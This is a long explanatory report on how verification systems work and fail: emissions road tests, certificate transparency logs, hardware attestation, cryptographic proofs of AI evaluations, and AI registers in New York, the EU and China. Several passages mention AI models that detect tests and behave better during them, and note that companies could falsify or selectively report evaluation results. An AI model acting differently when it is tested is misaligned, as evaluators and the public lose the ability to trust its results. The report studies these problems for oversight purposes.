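After the scandal, the UK Government's *Vehicle emissions testing programme* (2016) tested 37 popular diesel models. Those approved under the latest standard, Euro 6, emitted on average about six times the limit on the road. The investigators found no test-recognising software outside the Volkswagen group, but many manufacturers reduced exhaust treatment in cool weather, saying this protected the engine. European laboratories tested cars at between 20 and 30°C, so a car could pass the test and still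 pollute heavily on an ordinary winter day without software to detect the test. US regulators later brought cases over alleged defeat devices against other companies, including Fiat Chrysler and Daimler.

The EU made a road test compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A tester fits portable instruments to the car and drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, covering roughly equal distances in towns, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so a manufacturer can't prepare for one fixed schedule of speeds, and software can less easily distinguish the test from ordinary driving.

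The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The EU at first allowed 2.1 times as much (168 milligrams) on the road. It justified the margin partly by the lower accuracy of portable instruments and partly by the time manufacturers needed to adapt. It then reduced the factor to 1.43 (114 milligrams) and later to 1.1 (88 milligrams).

In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC reported that diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted on average 76% less nitrogen oxides in its tests than earlier Euro 6 models. Manufacturers had fitted better exhaust treatment, which they could have done sooner. But this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the road test, because the EU also introduced a more demanding laboratory test, and the scandal put manufacturers under pressure from courts and customers.

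The road test still excludes trips where the temperature or altitude is outside a set range, or where the driver accelerates too hard. In 2020 the campaign group Transport & Environment published tests of two new diesel models that released large bursts of particles while burning soot out of their filters. A filter does this every few hundred kilometres, so many official trips would miss it. Testing in a wider range of conditions would catch more of this pollution, but the results would vary more, and a manufacturer could more easily dispute a failure.

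American regulators instead made their tests less predictable. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests. The agency declined to describe the checks in advance. Evaluators face a similar problem with AI models that show signs of detecting that they are being tested.

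A road test also needs a tester who can fail the car without losing business. European manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories that test new models for approval, and they can choose which country's authority to apply to. Since September 2020, national authorities have had to test a sample of cars already on the market. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

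## Website certificates: public logs that browsers enforce

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that links the site's name to an encryption key. A company called an issuer, or certificate authority, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust dozens of issuers, and in the early 2010s any of them could sign a false certificate for any website without the owner finding out. Browsers now reject certificates that the issuer has not entered in public logs. Apple has applied the same idea to the software behind its AI services, and researchers have proposed related ways to prove the results of AI safety tests.

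### The DigiNotar break-in

On 17 June 2011 an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and on 10 July produced the first false certificate. *Black Tulip*, the report of the official investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates and tampered with the activity records DigiNotar kept on them, so a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that no other false certificates had been issued.

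DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. DigiNotar cancelled the certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google's websites. For weeks, attackers used that one to pose as Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

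The attack became public on 28 August because a Gmail user saw a warning in Google's browser, Chrome, and asked about it on a help forum. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, but not for most other websites. Browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt.

### From the issuer to the log to the browser

Google could not have looked up the false certificate, because nobody kept a public list of what issuers had signed. Three of its engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, designed a system of such lists. It works in four steps:

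1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a near-final version to a public log. Anyone can read the log, and a false entry counts as a violation even if the issuer never completes the certificate.
2. The log returns a signed receipt, in which its operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The website sends the browser the certificate with its receipt. The browser checks the signature and refuses to connect normally if the receipt is missing or invalid. Many browsers require receipts from at least two logs.
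4. Monitors download the new entries and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request. Large companies may do this themselves, and others can use an alert service.

The third step deals with omissions, which are hard to detect in nuclear inspections and trial registers. An issuer can leave a certificate out of the logs, but then browsers won't accept it. An attacker therefore has to use either a certificate that browsers reject or one that the victim can see in the logs. Medical journals set a similar condition, which a drug company could escape by not publishing, but an attacker who wants to deceive people using a browser can't avoid the browser's check.

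Chrome began to require receipts for all new certificates in 2018. Apple's Safari did so later that year, and Firefox followed in 2025.

### A log with four entries

Outsiders also need to know that a log's operator has not quietly deleted or changed an entry. The logs let them check this with a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes. A hash function, written H here, turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

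Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator first hashes each of them to get a, b, c and d, then combines the hashes in pairs:

g = H(a, b)

h = H(c, d)

root = H(g, h).

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only d and g. The person checking already has C and can compute c from it, then h from c and d, and finally the root from g and h. If the result matches the signed root, C is in the log. The operator could not invent values of d and g that would give the right root for a certificate that isn't there. (The real design also marks single entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

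Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. That is two for four entries and 30 for a billion, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Thirty hashes take up less than a kilobyte. *Certificate Transparency Search*, the search service at ctlogs.dev, reports 127.4 billion entries in the current and archived logs it covers. If they were all in one tree, a proof would need 37 hashes.

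A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If the log grows from four certificates to eight, the new root should be H(k, l), where k is the old root and l is the combined hash of the four new certificates. The operator supplies l, and anyone who kept k can calculate H(k, l) and compare it with the new root. If the operator had deleted B or altered A, the first half of the tree would no longer hash to k, and the operator could not find an l that gave the new root. For a log with a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

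A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to a victim's browser and the other to monitors, and each tree would pass its own checks. If people compared the signed roots they had received, they would discover this, and the two signatures would prove who was responsible. Laurie and colleagues left the method for exchanging roots to a later document.

### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

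The proofs show that a certificate is in the log, not that the issuer had permission to create it. The website's owner has to recognise a false entry, and may not be checking the log.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs public logs and a service that warns customers about false certificates. It also runs 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission and entered them in public logs. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that it learned of them only in September 2025, from outsiders, and that its staff mishandled the first two reports.

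Cloudflare's alert system did not work for certificates that name a numerical address. The company also had so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not review every new one by hand, and it had not switched on alerts for all of its own sites. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

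Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices did not. Cloudflare called the discovery of the certificates "a lucky one". Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require a log receipt, so the certificates would still have worked if Fina had left them out of the logs.

### How Symantec lost its place in browsers

In September 2015 Google searched the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. It came from Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more by searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for existing websites and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

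Symantec's first count was therefore less than 1% of the eventual total. An auditor relying on the company's own investigation would have greatly underestimated the problem. At the time, Chrome required logging only for a premium type of certificate, which happened to include the google.com certificate. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list reported more questionable certificates from Symantec. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision and had known about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a timetable for rejecting all certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

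Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and began rejecting the rest that October. Visitors to a website that still used one saw a full-page warning, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*. No court or regulator had to act, because the logs made detection likely and the browsers could punish an issuer severely by cutting it off from its market.

But the punishment took three years from the first discovery, partly because so many websites depended on Symantec that an immediate ban would have disrupted much of the web. The process also gave a great deal of power to Google, which designed the logging system, ran some of the logs, made the most popular browser and had been a victim of the false certificates. By 2017 it had also set up its own certificate issuer. Other browser makers supported the decision and much of the debate took place in public, which made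 it harder for Google to abuse its power.

### Guessable keys and new rules in 2026

On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to the Indian certificate issuer eMudhra were easy to guess. Anyone who knew them could sign certificates for any website. Each key should have been a random number with about 10^115 possible values, but all eight were below 256. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second. The keys had been exposed for 17 months.

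In *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Jackson told other software makers that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had blocked the keys within three hours of receiving the report. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's block took effect without a browser update. No website certificate signed with these keys had ever appeared in the logs, so Google could also reassure users that Chrome would not by default have trusted a forged one before the block. The logs gave much better evidence than the records available after the DigiNotar attack, where a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing because the intruder controlled the records. eMudhra did not control the logs, and a forger would have had to use them to deceive Chrome.

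This reasoning doesn't apply to most other software. Helme warns that many tools that download programs and updates check neither the logs nor whether an issuer has cancelled a certificate. An attacker could have used a forged certificate against them without leaving a public trace.

eMudhra announced that it would leave the business. Its answers about how it handled its other keys did not satisfy Google, which decided to reject newer certificates from its remaining line as well. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) bases the cutoff on the date of the earliest log receipt. An issuer can write a false date on a certificate, but the date on the receipt comes from the log.

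Google has also been extending logging to certificates that never reach a browser. Its policy had recommended that issuers log every finished certificate within 24 hours, according to a passage quoted in a Mozilla (2026) incident record. DigiCert told customers that the policy would make logging compulsory by 15 June 2026, and began to log even its test certificates. Logs still can't reveal a certificate that an issuer fails to log in breach of this policy, if an attacker uses it only against software that doesn't require a receipt.

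Browsers also reject certificates from honest issuers that make logging mistakes. When logs changed over to new versions, the blog agwa.name found 16 issuers in one week whose certificates some or all major browsers rejected for this reason.

The logs are expensive to run and sometimes fail. The newsletter Feisty Duck noted that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, has replaced its original logs with a newer design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) scheduled the original logs to close on 28 February 2026.

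A larger change may follow, because issuers need signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. These are much longer than today's signatures, and Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping them in would break about 5% of connections. Let's Encrypt plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. The issuer puts many certificates in one tree and signs the root, and each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Logging then becomes part of issuing a certificate. Cloudflare hopes to issue its first quantum-safe certificates in early 2027 (Rijo, *Cloudflare targets Q1 2027 for its first quantum-safe web certificates*, 2026).

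### Apple's public log of AI software

A person who sends a private question to an AI service usually has to trust the company's promise not to keep or read it. In June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. One of Apple's five requirements for the system was "verifiable transparency", which means that outside researchers should be able to check whether the servers protect privacy as the company promises.

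The system depends on attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a record of the software it is running. A chip in the server holds a secret signing key that the server's software cannot read. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, and the chip signs the hash. A user's device can check the signature to confirm exactly which version is running, but the hash alone doesn't show whether that version is safe.

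Apple enters the hash of every version of its server software in a public, append-only log. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple installed a version that copied users' questions, iPhones would refuse to send it anything unless Apple logged it, and researchers could then see that it existed.

Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can download each version, examine it and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple has published the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. But for most of the system, researchers get only the finished program, which is much harder to understand than source code.

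Apple also designs the chips, runs the servers and certifies that the signing keys belong to genuine hardware. Researchers can't inspect the chips in Apple's data centres, although an outside observer monitors some of the company's checks there. So although the evidence about the software is public, outsiders still rely partly on Apple to show that real servers run it. The checks cover only privacy, so someone could verify all of them without learning whether the AI model gives dangerous advice.

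Other companies have since built similar systems. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. The system uses AMD and Nvidia processors, and Meta said an outside party would keep the log of software hashes. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, on its own chips, and hired the security firm NCC Group to review it. Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the messaging app Signal, created the chatbot Confer, whose server software is published in a form that others can rebuild. If the hash of their copy matches the one the server attests to, they know the server is running the published code.

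### When the owner attacks the hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the data that passed through. From that data they extracted the secret attestation keys of fully updated Intel and AMD systems. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that approved software is running when it isn't.

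The attack requires physical access to the server, which chipmakers generally don't promise to protect against. That is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but it is a serious weakness if the company being inspected owns the servers, because its staff can open the machines. An inspector might need seals and cameras as well as signatures, much as at a nuclear storage site. The same weakness matters for proposals to use attestation on AI chips to check international limits.

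### Proving which test an AI model took

When an AI company publishes a safety score, outsiders usually can't tell whether it ran the stated test on the model it sells. The company doesn't want to hand over the model, and the people who wrote the test may want to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The company loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the score with an attestation that includes hashes of the model, the questions and the testing software. If the company's public service later attests to the same model hash, users know they are getting the model that was tested.

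The researchers built a prototype and used it to test Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The prototype was slow because it ran without the graphics processors that AI companies normally use. Newer graphics processors can protect their own memory. In 2024, Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, found that the protection slowed Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. An enclave is therefore fast enough for routine tests, but someone with a stolen attestation key could forge the result.

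A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust hardware. It lets a company prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it. It then proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer to a given question. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) suggests combining such proofs into a certificate of a model's test results.

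Producing these proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An ordinary run takes seconds at most. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take about 250 hours. Proofs would take far longer for the largest models, which are many times bigger, and for safety tests that let a model work on a task for hours.

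An auditor could save time by having the company commit to all 1,000 answers and then asking it to prove 60 chosen at random, which would take 15 hours. This sample would probably expose widespread falsification. But if the company had falsified only the one answer that revealed a dangerous ability, the auditor would have a 6% chance of catching it.

Neither method stops a company from running a test 20 times and publishing only the best result, much as drug researchers have selectively reported outcomes. To prevent that, the company would have to register each test in advance or enter every run in a public log. Cryptography also can't establish that the test was a good one. A model that detects a test might behave better during it than afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, and the attestation or proof would still be valid. Human auditors would have to judge whether the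 test's questions and conditions resemble the model's actual use.

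## Registers of AI systems in use: New York City, the European Union and China

Software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan affects people who may never learn that it exists. New York City requires employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union is setting up a database of AI systems for sensitive uses, and China makes companies register many public AI services before launch. In New York and the EU, companies first decide for themselves whether the rules cover them, so an outsider who finds no audit or database entry often can't tell whether anyone has broken the law.

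### New York's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates in the city that they use the tool.

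The auditor calculates how often the software selects people from each group and compares the groups:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If the software selects 200 of 1,000 men for interview (20%) and 150 of 1,000 women (15%), the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 lets employers keep using a tool whatever its ratio. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) warns employers that a low published ratio could help someone sue them under other laws, which gives an employer with a biased tool a reason not to publish anything.

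The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the city enforces the penalty, an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000.

The audits can differ a great deal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some past data if they disclose this. The employer or the software's vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that three firms produced more than half of the published audits.

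### What a missing notice means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but don't prove it. An employer with no audit on its website may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a person's judgement. An employer is exempt if it treats the score as one factor among several and gives it no extra weight, but people outside the company can't see how much weight a recruiter gives it.

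The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody knows. If 10% used them, about 39 employers should have posted an audit, and 46% of those did. If 60% used them, the compliance rate was 8%. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the absence of a posted audit is not evidence of a violation.

Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said the law gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most automated hiring tools. Ben Fichter, whose company has audited tools for dozens of vendors, said that many employers consider themselves exempt because their software doesn't entirely replace human judgement.

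Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they were exempt. Drug companies created a similar doubt when they published mostly favourable trials, but registration at least lets others see when a trial's results are missing.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and also found few: 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% use some kind of hiring software. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

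### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period reviewed. When the state's auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the department.

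Few rejected candidates could have complained, because they would have had to know that software had assessed them and that the employer owed them a notice. An employer that did not disclose its use of the software therefore made a complaint less likely.

The department had checked 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. They couldn't confirm these because they couldn't tell from a website how an employer uses its software. Still, the difference between the two counts suggests that the city was probably missing violations it could have investigated.

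The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. More inspections would make violations more likely to be detected, but an inspector would still need evidence held by the employer to show that a tool meets the law's narrow definition.

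The city government also has trouble listing its own AI. Its agencies report their algorithmic tools each year for a public inventory. In August, City & State (2026) described a report in which DiNapoli's office criticised the city for relying on agencies to disclose what they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest inventory, from March, contained a record number of tools, but that inventory may still be incomplete.

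### The EU's database and its closed section

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many more uses than New York's law. Its Annex III lists sensitive areas such as biometric identification, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The Act generally treats AI systems for the uses listed there as high-risk, and their makers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. It calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider and an organisation that uses it the deployer. (It has separate duties for the general-purpose models behind many of these systems.)

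The European Commission's *Article 49* requires a provider to register a high-risk system from Annex III in an EU database before selling it or putting it into use. The Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what an entry must contain, including the system's name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, its instructions, and a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices can also be high-risk, but this database does not cover it.

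Public authorities must also register the high-risk systems they use, with a summary of how each may affect people's fundamental rights. Private deployers don't have to register. A job applicant could learn from the database that a ranking tool is on sale in Spain, but not that a particular Spanish company uses it. The Act separately requires the company to tell the applicant that it uses the tool, but the applicant can't use the database to check whether it has. New York requires employers to disclose that they use such tools, but has no list of the tools on the market.

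The entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control are in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, the entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of its effects on rights. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers.

Secrecy has some justification, because a smuggler who knew how a border system selects travellers might avoid being selected. But governments use these systems to decide whom to search, detain or turn away, and the people affected can't choose a different provider. Makauskaite-Samuole (2025), in *Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's transparency rules for high-risk AI favour law enforcement.

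### When a provider exempts its own system

A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. The Commission's *Article 6* allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
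3. It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares material for a later assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify under the first condition. Software that predicts which applicants will perform well would not, because it profiles them, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone.

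The provider must write down its reasons before launch and give them to the authorities on request. It must also enter the exempted system in the database. This addresses part of New York's problem, since an exemption leaves a record that others can question. If a provider claimed in the database that a tool for ranking applicants performed only a narrow procedural task, a regulator who might otherwise never have heard of the tool could easily see the contradiction.

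National authorities can use the database to choose which systems to check. Under the Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that has sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system and can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules faces a fine. The maximum fine for large companies that breach high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

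The database will still miss some systems. A provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it or record why. If a provider has exempted a policing or border system, even the closed entry leaves out which of the four conditions the provider relied on, so officials have to ask.

### What the EU changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have abolished the duty to register exempted systems. The legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, restored that duty. The final law was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

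The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the registration of exempted systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it no longer requires providers to summarise their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where the system is available. Providers must still name the condition they rely on. Readers can compare that condition with the system's stated purpose, but only the authorities can ask for the reasoning.

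The amendments also delay the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't expressly cover the article on registration, which is in a different part of the Act. But it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so registration has little to apply to before December 2027. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, also gives December 2027 as the date for registration.

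Many older systems may never enter the database. If a provider launches a hiring tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the tool's design afterwards, the high-risk rules won't apply to the tool. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For years, a missing entry could mean that a system is old, that its provider thinks it is outside Annex III, or that the provider has broken the law.

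Providers also lack final guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with examples, and Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* reports that the Commission took comments on a draft until 23 June.

### Regulators who can look inside

Public entries are short partly because companies treat the details of their systems as trade secrets, which can keep outsiders from seeing how even a simple decision tree works. The Act therefore gives regulators much more information than the public. Regulators can demand technical documents and, under stricter conditions, source code, but must keep what they learn confidential. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) calls this "qualified transparency" and argues that it could reduce the secrecy that has made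 harmful systems hard to challenge.

For this to work, Söderlund argues, regulators need technical and legal expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce the rules. The Act's text provides for all of these. But most providers assess their own high-risk systems before launch, so a regulator may not examine one until something has gone wrong. National authorities must also oversee a very wide range of systems, some so complex that their own developers can't fully explain them.

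An expert with access to the code can find problems that no reader of a public database could. The public has to trust the expert, as with any confidential inspection, but regulators could publish how many exemptions they checked and overturned without revealing trade secrets.

### China's two filings

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs two related systems. The first, in force since March 2022, requires companies to register certain algorithms that recommend or rank content. Companies describe each algorithm's type and purpose and submit an assessment of its risks. They have ten working days after the service starts to do this, so the system is mainly for disclosure. The CAC publishes a short description of each algorithm but keeps the rest of the file confidential.

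Rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, followed in August 2023. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing", because companies file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with its provincial office. Officials review the generative service before the public can use it, so this second filing works like a licence despite its official name.

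Companies do much of the testing themselves or hire someone to do it. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance telling them to sample their training data and check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, of which at least 90% had to be acceptable. They also had to try at least 300 questions from a list of those the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95%. The model also had to answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted questions, so a company couldn't pass by making its model refuse everything.

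Officials then test the model with their own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that many of these questions were about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A company can prepare its model for the questions on its own list, but it is less likely to predict the ones officials ask.

China had registered 64 generative AI services by December 2023, according to the state-run *China Daily* (Cui, 2025). By the end of 2024 it had registered 302, plus 105 applications that used a registered model and needed only a simpler local registration (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*). The totals reached 748 services and 435 applications by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). China registered another 48 services and 46 applications in January and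 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*), bringing the totals to 796 services and 481 applications.

According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, China's new rules require providers of AI companions to submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The second assessment can reflect how people have used the service.

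### A register that can also censor

China requires providers to register a generative AI service if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot for the public would normally have to be registered, but AI that a company uses only inside its own factory would not, even if a failure there could injure someone.

The tests mix political control with consumer protection. They cover discrimination, privacy and false information, but also content that undermines "core socialist values" or the authority of the state. A model can fail for explaining how to make a weapon or for answering a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Freedom House, an American human rights group, has criticised China for extending its censorship to chatbots.

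The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass but not the rejected applications or the test results, so outsiders can't tell which kind of failure kept a service off the market. An entry in the list shows that officials accepted the service, but it doesn't give independent researchers evidence that the service is safe or show users which subjects the model has learned to avoid.

Any government that can block an AI service before launch could misuse that power. Defining safety more narrowly, disclosing the reasons for a refusal and letting courts overturn it would limit abuse. New York and the EU avoid much of the danger because failing to register doesn't normally stop a company from launching its product, although Article 83 of the EU's AI Act lets authorities later restrict or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider persistently fails to register it.

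| | Who first decides whether a system is covered | Who checks it | What an unregistered system risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer | An auditor whom the employer or vendor pays; the city, mostly after complaints | Fines for the employer |
| European Union | The provider, whom an authority can overrule | Usually the provider before launch; authorities can inspect later | Withdrawal from the market and fines for the provider |
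| China | The company, but officials can order it to register | The company, then officials before launch | Being shut down, since it has no right to serve the public |

China's checks before launch leave companies the least room to exempt themselves quietly, but they also give officials the most power over what people can read. Without such checks, New York could still make it easier to tell why an employer has published no audit. It could require employers that consider their hiring software exempt to publish the software's name and the reason for the exemption, much as the EU will require of providers. Some employers would still publish nothing, but an inspector who found the software in use would no longer have to prove how much weight a recruiter gave its score.

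## Laws that make frontier AI developers register and report

The registers in New York City, the EU and China mostly cover AI built for a particular use or offered to the public. Other laws apply to the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU requires these developers to notify the European Commission. California has required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York State will do the same from January 2027 and will also require the largest to register. Both states can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety plan, but neither state's law sets up routine inspections to check whether developers follow their plans.

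### Proposals for a register of models

In 2023 only the AI companies knew what they were building and how they were testing it. *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments find out by requiring developers to register their largest models. Each developer would tell the government in confidence about its models' size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would keep the models and data files. A developer that gave deceptive or inadequate information could lose its registration, and nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model.

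The ban on use would make customers help enforce registration. A bank that wanted to buy a chatbot service would ask the supplier for proof of registration, much as a browser checks a website for a log receipt. But the ban would have little effect on a company that kept its most powerful model for its own research, because there would be no customer to ask for proof.

Hadfield also co-wrote a much more detailed plan, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). An entry would name the developer and give the model's size, general design, training data, hardware, security measures and test results. It would also state whether the developer lets anyone download the model. The government would keep sensitive details confidential. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any of four conditions:

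- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- The developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running.
- The developer used at least 10^23 operations, and the model specialises in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or makes such work easier.

Size, data and computing are closely related. A common rule of thumb is

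training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens.

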